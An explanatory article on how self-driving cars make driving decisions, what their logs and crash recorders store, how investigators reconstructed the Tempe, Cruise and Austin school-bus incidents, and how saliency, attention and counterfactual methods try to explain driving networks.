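# Self-driving cars: explaining their decisions, measuring their performance and anticipating their failures

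## How a self-driving car reaches a driving decision

A self-driving car steers, brakes and accelerates through traffic without a human driver. The hardware and software that drive it are called its automated driving system (ADS). The best-known use of an ADS is the robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail with an app. Passengers can see where the car goes, but not the estimates and scores that made it slow down or change lanes. After a near miss, an investigator can ask a human driver what she saw, but to find out what an ADS detected, the investigator has to examine recorded data, software and neural networks, which contain millions of numbers that no programmer chose by hand.

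### Automated driving and driver assistance

Many ordinary cars can hold a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, and some can follow a route across a city. If a human must supervise, the system is only driver assistance, and the human is still the driver, however little they do. With an automated driving system (ADS), no human has to watch the road while the system is on. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes a widely used scale of automation from Level 0 to Level 5, on which ADSs start at Level 3. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means they drive themselves within set limits and must be able to stop safely without human help when something goes wrong.

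Tesla's Robotaxi service carries passengers without a driver in parts of several US cities, but the Full Self-Driving system in its customers' cars still requires supervision. According to UA.News' *Tesla names Q2 2027 timeline for unsupervised FSD in US* (2026), the company may lift that requirement in the second quarter of 2027, but only in the zones where its robotaxis already operate.

Such limits form the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to drive. An ODD can shrink as well as grow. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas until November 2026. Then, as Scripps News reported, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways after incidents that included three cars entering an active construction zone,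 and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets. A map of permitted roads can't fully prevent such incidents, because a work crew can close a lane overnight and leave the car in conditions it handles badly on a road it is allowed to use.

When the ADS meets a situation it cannot resolve, it can send a request to remote assistance staff, who answer its queries or suggest a path or lane. The ADS keeps driving throughout and has to act on any suggestion itself. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told senators at a February hearing that some of these staff work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance. They do not drive the vehicles," he said. A separate team in the United States deals with emergency responders after a collision. Senator Ed Markey objected that the remote workers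 might have to intervene in a split second. If Waymo's description is right, they cannot intervene that way, and the car has to make every split-second reaction itself.

In remote driving, a person far away can steer and brake the car. Some Tesla rides that appeared unsupervised had a connection to remote human drivers, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). Anyone explaining a manoeuvre on such a ride must first establish whether software or a person made it.

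If the ADS cannot continue safely, for example because a sensor has failed, it brings the car to a stable stopped state called a minimal risk condition. The side of the road is usually the best place to stop, but sometimes the car has to stop in its lane. The risk is minimal only relative to the remaining options, because a stationary car is still an obstacle. A power outage in San Francisco, for instance, left numerous robotaxis standing in busy streets.

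### Who runs driverless services in late 2026

Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Stumpf also relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. State regulatory data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, about 357,000 a week, and that it now drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger.

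Tesla has covered much less distance. It reported nearly 2 million miles without driver supervision by the end of September, mostly on low-speed routes, according to UA.News. But it had more vehicles than Waymo on Texas's register of automated vehicles in November, 1,507 against 1,321. Registered cars are not necessarily carrying riders, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

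In China the largest figures come from Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxi service. Its cars had covered more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October and the service was present in 30 cities, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, an article on the company's quarterly results. The 30 cities seem to include some, such as London, where Apollo Go is still testing. The distance includes driving with a safety operator on board. When the total stood at 350 million kilometres in August, Baidu (2026) put the fully driverless part at 240 million, or about 150 million miles. In an earlier release, Baidu (2026) counted 3.2 million fully driverless rides in the first quarter of the year. Its competitor Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*, and is aiming for 3,500 in 20 cities by the end of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's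 *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market?* (2026).

### One decision, stage by stage

In the older, simpler design, an ADS is a chain of separate programs, each passing its result to the next, and the whole chain runs many times a second. For example, if a car is travelling at 25 mph, or about 11 metres per second, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 metres ahead, the car has less than two seconds before it reaches her.

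The car first senses its surroundings. Cameras capture images of the street, and lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast things are approaching. Not every car has all three sensors; Tesla relies on cameras. If a van blocks most of the car's view of a pedestrian, the first visible sign of them may be a head above the bonnet or a pair of shoes.

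Next, the software groups the raw measurements into objects and classifies them. It draws a box around the new shape and assigns it probabilities, perhaps 85% pedestrian, 10% cyclist and 5% something else. It also matches the object with whatever was in the same place a moment earlier, because it can estimate speed from camera images only by comparing several of them. When someone has just appeared, the software therefore has a fairly good estimate of her position but a poor estimate of her speed, which matters most at that moment.

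The prediction stage uses these estimates to predict what could happen next and how probable each outcome is. For example, the pedestrian may stay beside the van or walk on into the car's lane. The planner, the part of the ADS that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds, then compares candidate paths against these possible outcomes and picks one. Finally, the control stage converts the chosen path into steering angles and brake pressure and corrects any drift from it.

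The car then repeats the process with new measurements. Braking results from many small choices in which slowing down is repeatedly the best option, though a passenger experiences them as a single decision.

### How one probability changes the choice

Here is a toy version of the planner's comparison, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the predicted probability that the pedestrian walks into the car's path, and let *c* be the chance of hitting her on a given path if she does. The planner adds *r* penalty points for breaking a road rule and *d* points for lost progress, and it chooses the path with the lowest total:

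$$\text{cost} = 10{,}000 \times p \times c + r + d$$

| Candidate path | *c* | *r* | *d* | Cost if *p* = 0.1% | Cost if *p* = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane and speed | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | **4** | 120 |
| Keep lane and brake | 0.01 | 0 | 8 | 8.1 | **11** |
| Swing left across the centre line | 0.05 | 10 | 2 | 12.5 | 27 |

While the pedestrian stands still beside the van, the prediction stage puts *p* at 0.1% and the car keeps its speed. She turns towards the road, *p* rises to 3%, and braking wins. Nothing else in the table has changed. The switch happens where 4,000*p* = 8 + 100*p*, at a probability of about 0.2%. (A real planner compares far more paths on more criteria, and one would hope that it treats a possible collision with a pedestrian more severely than this one does.)

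Now suppose that she is already walking and the prediction stage still gives 0.1%. The car keeps its speed. The planner has calculated correctly from a wrong prediction made one stage earlier, so an engineer who adjusted the planner would be repairing the wrong part.

The same behaviour can also have different causes. If *p* stays at 0.1% and the weight on collisions rises from 10,000 to 100,000, the three costs become 40, 9 and 17, and the car brakes again. A bystander could not distinguish a car that predicted the pedestrian's step from one that did not but had a more cautious setting, though someone with the stored values of *p* and the weights could do so immediately.

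### One network in place of the stages

An end-to-end model replaces the separately built stages with one neural network, trained to turn sensor input into a planned path, so there may be no *p* to look up. In the simplest training method, imitation learning, developers adjust the network until its paths resemble those that human drivers took in recorded scenes. In reinforcement learning, they train it in a simulator that rewards good driving. Some recent methods start from recordings but also score paths the human driver did not take.

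A good argument for using a single network is that it can learn to use details that a staged system might discard. A staged system might reduce a pedestrian to a box with a position and a speed, so the planner never receives other information, such as the fact that she is glancing at her phone. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026) says Tesla has repeatedly argued that end-to-end networks fed by cameras are the core of the solution.

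In *Driving the Wrong Way*, a study of what end-to-end driving models learn internally, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) note that these models perform very well on benchmarks of recorded scenes but lack the clear interfaces at which engineers used to test each module. Debugging then becomes an expensive cycle of selecting new data and retraining, guided mostly by best guesses. An engineer can still examine the input, the chosen path and the activity inside the network, but that activity has no labels to show what it represents.

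Many designs fall between the two. GTRS, one of the research models that Motzkus and Bernhard examined, is a trained network, but it scores a large set of candidate paths and has a separate output for each criterion, among them collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and making progress. Something like the table above therefore survives at the end of the network. Another design they describe keeps readable layers in the middle, with separate pictures of the drivable area, the lane markings and the other road users, although a developer has to adopt that particular architecture to get them. Developers can also put a conventional rule-checker after a learned planner and let it reject paths. (Some newer models produce sentences about their driving too, and whether those sentences are true is a separate matter.)

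A readable score still doesn't explain why the model gave it. Motzkus and Bernhard traced which internal features of GTRS influenced which outputs, and found that a feature responding to a car close ahead also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. They interpret this as a correlation the model had picked up, because a car close in front often means a junction or a red light. So an engineer who took a high traffic-light score as evidence that the model had seen the light could be mistaken.

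Test results will not necessarily expose this. Suppose that in 98 of 100 recorded red-light scenes, another car has already stopped ahead. A model that has learned only to stop behind cars will get those 98 right and have an excellent average, but it would not stop at a red light on an empty road. When two cues nearly always occur together, the average hardly depends on which one the model uses. The average can also hide an input that the model does not use at all. When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's images from the input to iPad, the other model they studied, the internal features they were monitoring did not change. They suspect that other models trained on the same data may also make no use of the rear camera.

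### Three questions about one stop

Suppose the car on the 25 mph street brakes and stops four metres short of the pedestrian. It may have braked because of the pedestrian or because of the van's shadow. Finding the cause requires the car's records and tests that change something in the scene to see whether the car still brakes.

Whether the car should have braked as it did is a separate question, and answering it requires a standard from outside the software, such as what a careful human driver would have done. That driver might have slowed for the van before anybody appeared, in which case the car braked late even though it hurt no one.

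Knowing why a car stopped and whether it was right to stop is not enough to predict where it will fail next. That requires examining how it behaves in other conditions, such as around children, at night, in rain and at roadworks, preferably before it encounters them on the road. A car can also make the right decision for an unreliable reason. For example, a car that stopped for a pedestrian because it detected the person's shadow may not stop for the next pedestrian under a cloudy sky.

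## What the car records and how a decision is reconstructed

An investigator who wants to know why the car on the 25 mph street braked starts with whatever data it stored in those two seconds. What she can learn depends on which records she can access. The developer's logs may contain nearly everything that passed through the ADS, whereas the crash recorder in an ordinary car stores little more than speed, braking and a few similar signals.

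### What the developer's logs contain

The largest part of a full log is the raw sensor data, meaning the camera images, lidar points and radar returns before the software has interpreted them. An investigator needs this data to check for herself whether the pedestrian's head was visible above the van's bonnet. A single 8-megapixel camera taking ten uncompressed colour images a second produces 240 megabytes a second, or 864 gigabytes an hour, and a robotaxi can have more than a dozen cameras. Storing all of this data would be very expensive even with compression, so a developer has good reason to save mainly what was recorded around a collision, a hard stop or a request for help.

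Object tracks take up far less space than camera images. A track is a numbered entry for one object, which the ADS updates many times a second with the object's position, speed and class probabilities. If the car follows 100 objects and stores 20 four-byte numbers for each ten times a second, it records 80 kilobytes a second, one three-thousandth of the camera's output. The investigator can see from the tracks that the software gave the new object an 85% probability of being a pedestrian, but she needs the images to tell whether it was one.

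Planned paths are useful mainly if the developer also stored the ones the planner rejected. The chosen path shows only that the planner picked braking, but an investigator who also has the costs the planner assigned to the alternatives, as in the toy planner's table, can see why. An end-to-end model may produce no such list, but if the developer has kept the images and the exact version of the network, an engineer can rerun the network on those images and recompute its internal activity.

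The remaining entries are short and time-stamped. They include mode changes, such as the ADS switching on or starting to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, and the messages between the car and remote assistance. Ideally, the log also contains the pictures the remote worker was looking at when she answered.

Industry bodies have tried to standardise the minimum data a self-driving car should record, through voluntary recommendations. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles (ADS-DVs)* (2020) recommends 39 data elements, 25 of them taken or adapted from older standards and 14 new ones for driverless vehicles. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) defines a common record format and notes that the ADS's data could be the only first-hand record of a collision.

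### The crash recorder in ordinary cars

An event data recorder (EDR) is a small memory that saves a few seconds of vehicle data when it detects a crash. The usual American version covers the five seconds before impact and samples speed and braking twice a second. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, adopted a rule that increases this to 20 seconds and ten samples a second. The UN working group on recorders also chose ten samples a second over two for the next version of its rule, despite industry objections about the burden, according to meeting notes summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rule-making. At 25 mph, a car moves 5.6 metres between samples at two samples a second and 1.1 metres at ten.

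The UN regulation on EDRs, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time from the data EDRs record. It also doesn't require manufacturers to add a sensor to supply a missing value. The exclusions protect drivers' privacy, but they also mean that an investigator with only the EDR could establish that the car slowed from 25 mph to zero, not that there had been a pedestrian.

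### The UN's recorder for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a framework requiring automated vehicles to have a separate recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), so that safety-relevant data is available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The framework has two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The other text, a global technical regulation, can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

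According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the DSSAD stores time-stamped events throughout a trip, including switching an automated driving feature on or off, leaving the ODD, and fallback responses (what the ADS does when it can't carry on normally). When a triggering event such as a collision occurs, it also stores a time series of vehicle dynamics and sensor information. The drafters then moved this guidance into the annexes of the two regulations (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

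Early drafts left open whether the time series had to include images. In April the working group agreed to make them mandatory, from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The amendments for the June vote added this requirement to the annexes and removed the square brackets that marked the data-recording provisions as unsettled. At 25 mph, a car travels about 78 metres in seven seconds, so the images from before the event would comfortably cover the pedestrian and the van.

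Near misses are not yet covered. According to its notes from March, the working group left them for a second phase of work because members had yet to clarify what counts as a near miss and what recording one would add to safety. If a car swerves around a child and touches nothing, its DSSAD may therefore record only a few time stamps.

In CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), Europe's automotive suppliers warn that excessive data retention would needlessly inflate cloud storage costs. The image rule seems fairly cheap, because fourteen seconds from the camera described above come to 3.4 gigabytes before compression, and collisions are rare. The suppliers' argument would be stronger against a rule that saved images of every near miss, since the thresholds for those could be reached many times a day.

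Regulation 185 is not yet binding. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object, and the regulation enters into force unless more than a fifth of them do. The global text changes nothing in the United States by itself, and the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the country will not copy it into its own regulations. But California law requires an autonomous vehicle to keep at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, over four times as long as the UN's window.

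### Who may read the data

Under the UN drafters' guidance, anyone with access to the car's display should be able to see whether the automated driving feature was on or off, though data-protection rules restrict access to the times when it was. The rest of the data must be retrievable through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, wherever the manufacturer stores it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The draft that Sidley analysed also required manufacturers to supply the information needed to interpret the data, because police can make little use of a column of numbers labelled only "object class 4".

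In Great Britain, if the on-off record in a car's data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) shows that the automated driving system (ADS) was driving, the company behind the ADS would be liable instead of the person in the driving seat, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary by the British transport consultancy TRL. TRL adds that regulators can use the time series to compare what the ADS did with what it should have done.

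National law determines who may use the standard interface to read a car's data. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent, a court order or an official safety investigation to access it. This limits an insurer's access to a private driver's data. But a robotaxi normally belongs to a company, so the company owns the data, not the passenger or a pedestrian the car hits.

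### Replaying a log

With a full log, engineers can feed the stored sensor data back into the driving software as if the car were on the road again. This is called log replay.

Engineers first have to reproduce the original decision by replaying the log. The replay needs the same software version, map and sensor calibration, and messages must arrive in the same order with the same delays. If a lidar scan reached the tracking software 50 milliseconds late on the road but arrives on time in the replay, the tracker may produce a different speed. Parallel calculations on graphics chips can also vary slightly from run to run, so it helps to replay the unchanged log several times before changing any input. If the car brakes in all ten of these replays, a single run in which a changed input stops the braking is informative, but if it brakes in only six, that run proves very little.

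Then they change one input at a time and leave everything else alone. In the earlier case, the prediction stage still gave 0.1% for a pedestrian who was already walking. An engineer gives the planner 3% instead, and it brakes, so the planner was not at fault. She then moves one stage back and replaces the logged track with the pedestrian's true position and speed, measured by hand from the images. If the prediction rises to 3%, the prediction software was working and the error came from sensing or tracking. If it stays at 0.1%, the prediction software was wrong even with good input.

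The engineer can test a change of software version in the same way, by running last month's log through this month's release and checking whether the decision differs. An end-to-end model has fewer places to intervene, so she may have to alter the images themselves or replace the whole network.

Replay becomes unreliable once the changed software drives differently from the car in the log. The recorded images no longer match the simulated car's position, so engineers must either generate new ones or look only at the first moments after the change.

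The other road users are a bigger problem, because in the replay they repeat what they did on the day. Suppose the logged car drove on at 11 metres per second with another car following 12 metres behind. In the replay, the new software brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The recorded follower keeps its speed and hits the simulated car two seconds later, although a real driver would probably have braked too. The error can also make the software look better than it is. If a cyclist gave way because the logged car kept going, the recorded cyclist will still give way to a version that hesitates at the junction, whereas a real cyclist might have set off.

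Engineers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react to the car. The result then depends on whether they behave like real people, which is hard to check for a specific person in the recording, such as a cyclist.

### Tempe, 2018: the discarded history

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's developmental ADS and a human operator in the driving seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used Uber's logs to reconstruct the last seconds in its report of November 2019:

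| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
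| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane; slowdown begins |

The car detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before it hit her, but the ADS never classified her as one. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history, so the object appeared to be stationary. Somebody walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about seven metres in 5.6 seconds, or roughly two lanes, but the software repeatedly discarded the earlier positions that would have shown this movement. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to predict a path, it assumed that the object would travel along its lane. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

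At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner generated a path around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, that path no longer worked and the ADS detected the danger, but Uber had programmed it to delay its response by one second. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and the delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. The slowdown began 0.2 seconds before impact.

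The car was about 22 metres away when the one-second pause began. Immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared would have cut its speed at impact to about 18 mph instead of 39, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure. The pause therefore made the crash much worse, but removing it would not have prevented the collision, because earlier errors in classification, tracking and prediction had already used up the time needed to avoid it.

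Speed and brake data alone would have suggested that the car detected nothing until just before the crash. Only Uber's internal logs showed that the software had kept changing its label for the pedestrian. A camera facing the operator showed her repeatedly looking down, and the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her. The agency gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as a contributing factor.

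The investigation also included reruns of the crash by Uber and Volvo. Uber told the NTSB that newer software, given the recorded sensor data, would have identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is decent evidence that Uber had fixed the faults behind the crash, but its engineers knew the case in advance, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled while the ADS was driving. Across 20 variations in the pedestrian's movements, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Those variations make the result more convincing than a single replay of the crash would be.

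### San Francisco, 2023: the misread impact

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report of January 2024 includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the collision-detection software had placed the impact on the side of the car instead of the front. After a frontal collision of this kind, the ADS should have stayed where it was. Instead it started to move out of traffic, as it was programmed to do after a side impact.

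A wide-angle camera on the car's left side captured the woman's legs throughout. The ADS detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, so its model of the scene contained no person under the car. Exponent could establish this because it had both the images and the software's outputs; from the outputs alone, it would have seemed that nobody was there.

People outside the company received less complete evidence. The first substantial clip the car sent Cruise's staff lasted 14 seconds and ended before the pull-over. (The UN's image window is also 14 seconds long. Whether it would have captured the dragging depends on when it starts and whether later contact triggers a new recording.) Staff obtained a 45-second version overnight. By the time Cruise met officials on 3 October, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel.

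Cruise's representatives played, or tried to play, the longer video in those meetings, but internet problems seem to have interrupted it. They did not tell the officials what it showed, and the company's first written crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators but found no evidence of a deliberate plan to mislead them. Cruise paid for the report, which is a reason to treat these conclusions with caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. The technical findings are more credible, because they rest on recordings and Cruise had little to gain from a finding that its software had misread a collision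 with a person.

### Austin, 2026: the wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. It then sent remote assistance the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the arms still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, including the Waymo, and nobody was hurt. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these details from the NTSB's preliminary findings.

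The human answer was plainly wrong. Whether the car's software also failed depends on the probability the ADS assigned to the signals being active, which the exchange does not show. Asking was sensible if that probability was 50%, but if it was 95%, one would want to know why a single "No" from the agent in Michigan could outweigh it. An engineer with the log could change the answer to "Yes" and see whether the car waits, then restore the "No" and raise the probability until the car waits anyway. She would also need the images the agent saw, because a clear view of the stop arms would call for a different repair than a blurred one.

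The video showed that the bus's signals were active, and the stored messages showed why the car moved. An investigator with only the video might well have concluded that the car's perception had missed the stop arms, especially since Waymo had already recalled its software over earlier school-bus violations. She would then have sent engineers to retrain a detector, even though a person had made the immediate error. There was no collision, so a recorder triggered only by crashes might have saved no video.

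### When the company holds the evidence

In all three cases, investigators depended heavily on data that the company controlled. Investigators sometimes also have an independent source. After a Waymo struck a student in Santa Monica in January, the NTSB had footage from a school's surveillance camera as well as from the car, Land Line reports. A private claimant may have neither the company's data nor an independent source, and may be unable to prove that the missing data exists.

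*Benavides v. Tesla* was a lawsuit over a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, involving Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the car had sent Tesla a package of video and vehicle data and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find this data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered traces of the upload from the car's Autopilot computer, and that Tesla found the file on its servers. Tesla's lawyers admitted that the company had handled the matter clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything.

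Both sides could use the data. Tesla argued that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator and was solely to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had detected what was ahead but had not given an adequate warning, and that Tesla should not have let drivers use it on such a road. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

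The plaintiffs could find the traces only because they had access to the car's computer. Someone injured by a robotaxi is in a weaker position because the operating company usually has both the car and the server. A DSSAD with a public interface would help her if a court let her use it, but it would give her only the events and the seconds of data that the rules require it to record. She would still need the company's software to replay the decision.

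## Tracing a decision to its causes in the scene and the network

An engineer who has the log and the software can replay the stop on the 25 mph street, but she still has to work out what in the images made the car brake. Several methods produce an explanation, usually a highlighted picture or a ranked list of causes. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually caused the decision. Some of these methods produce explanations that are convincing but not faithful.

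### Reading intermediate outputs and planner costs

In a staged ADS, the engineer can start with the logged numbers that each stage passed to the next, and subtract. When *p* was 3% in the toy planner's table, braking removed 117 points of collision risk and lost 8 points of progress. She can therefore report that the risk of hitting the pedestrian determined the decision, because *p* belonged to the pedestrian's track.

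Some end-to-end models offer something similar in the form of cost maps, which show the predicted cost of being at each location at successive moments (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025, *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). Other developers train the network to do extra tasks, such as estimating depth or labelling the road surface. These extra outputs show that the network had the information, but not that the path depended on it. For example, a depth output could correctly place the pedestrian 20 metres away even if the car braked because of the van's shadow.

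Separate scores can also be ambiguous. Motzkus and Bernhard point out that GTRS, which scores each candidate path on several criteria, gives its maximum traffic-light score when there is no traffic light in the scene. A perfect score could therefore mean a green light, a correct stop at a red light or no light at all. They suggest that future models score violations instead, so that a high score corresponds to something the camera can see.

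### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced an output. The usual calculation needs the image and the network's weights. If *a* is the amount of braking and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the brightness of pixel *i*, the map gives that pixel the value

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The gradient of the braking with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the braking would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels, so the method takes little computation.

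But the gradient describes only tiny changes, and it can be misleading when the network is already certain. Suppose that the braking output is

$$b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(8v-2)}}$$

where *v* runs from 0 (no pedestrian visible) to 1 (pedestrian in full view). At *v* = 0.25 the output is 50% and the gradient is 2. At *v* = 1 the output is 99.8% and the gradient is only 0.02, so the pedestrian almost vanishes from the heat map just when she is easiest to see. Yet removing her would cut the output to 12%.

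*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) found no notable use of gradient maps in end-to-end driving up to that time. The best-known early method instead used the activity in the network's layers. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) described it in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*. They wanted to know what PilotNet, a network built by the chip company NVIDIA to turn front-camera images into steering angles, steered by. PilotNet has five convolutional layers, which search the image for local patterns. The researchers averaged the activity in each layer, enlarged the deepest average to the size of the one before it and multiplied the two. They repeated this back through the layers until they had a mask the size of the image.

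The mask highlighted lane markings, the bases of parked cars and, on a road without paint, the grass at the edge. To test whether these regions affected the steering, the researchers widened them by 30 pixels and shifted them sideways while keeping the background still, then shifted only the background. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image, and shifting the background changed it much less. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions mattered on average, but weaker evidence about any one image, because the published result is a median and the widened regions include a lot of road around each object.

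### Attention maps and the masking test

In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built an attention map into the network itself. The network shrinks each image to a 10-by-20 grid and gives each cell a weight, with the 200 weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each cell's contents by its weight before computing the steering, so a cell with a weight near zero hardly affects the result.

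A high attention weight doesn't prove that a cell influenced the steering prediction, because later layers may not use what the cell contains. Trees can receive high weights because road signs often stand in the same part of the picture. Kim and Canny therefore added a causal filter. Their program scatters 500 points over the attention map, most densely where the weights are high, and groups neighbouring points into blobs. It then blacks out one blob at a time, runs the network again and measures how much worse the steering prediction becomes. It removes blobs that make no real difference from the final map.

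On two sets of driving recordings, 62% and 58% of the blobs in the attention map made no real difference to the steering, so most of what the unfiltered map highlighted was misleading. Adding attention reduced accuracy little, if at all. On one of those sets, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a comparable network without it.

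These percentages don't apply to a stop for a pedestrian, because the network only steered and Kim and Canny removed the frames in which the car was nearly stationary. Masking can also mislead, because a black patch may change the output simply by being unlike anything in the training images. If a red light and a pedestrian would each be enough to make the car brake, covering either one leaves the car braking, so the filter rejects both.

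Researchers can also delete objects from a top-down drawing of the scene, which leaves no black patch. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) shows how attention maps change after such deletions and includes examples in which the map misses the correct cause. For example, if the map leaves out some of the traffic in a right turn where a driver should look both ways, the driving model may not have used that traffic, or it may have used it without the map showing this.

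### The smallest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual is a changed version of the scene, used to test whether the decision would have been different. Instead of covering regions one by one, a program can search for the smallest change that flips the decision. If *x* is the original image, *f* the decision model and *y′* the opposite decision, the program looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

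where *d* measures how different two images are. The output is an edited picture, such as the same junction with a red light in place of a green one.

Taken literally, this search tends to fail. Many neural networks change their output after minute adjustments to thousands of pixels, and the resulting picture looks identical to the original and explains nothing. One remedy is an image generator *G*, which turns a list of numbers *z* into a realistic street scene. The program starts from *z*<sub>0</sub>, the numbers that reproduce the original, and adjusts *z* to minimise

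$$L\big(f(G(z)), y'\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z_0)$$

The first term shrinks as the model approaches the opposite decision, the second keeps the scene close to the original, and *λ* sets the balance between them.

*STEEX*, a method of this kind, edited images to change the model's decision from "move forward" to "stop". In the edited images, green lights faded and the brake lights of cars ahead came on. The texture of the road also changed slightly, which may mean that the model had learned an irrelevant cue. *STEEX* acknowledges that on a busy street, many other edits might change the same decision, such as adding road markings, reducing visibility or adding a pedestrian. Each run returns only one edit, and another run might return a different one.

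*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lets the user explore the role of particular objects. *SAFE* (2023) argues that when users select the features, the edited image may end up far from the point at which the decision flips. SAFE instead uses a saliency map to guide the edits, and in one example it changed "stop" to "go" by fading out the vehicle in front. It reports improvements of 53% and 55% over the earlier methods on two standard measures of image similarity and realism. Neither measures faithfulness, and a search that starts from a saliency map can repeat the map's errors.

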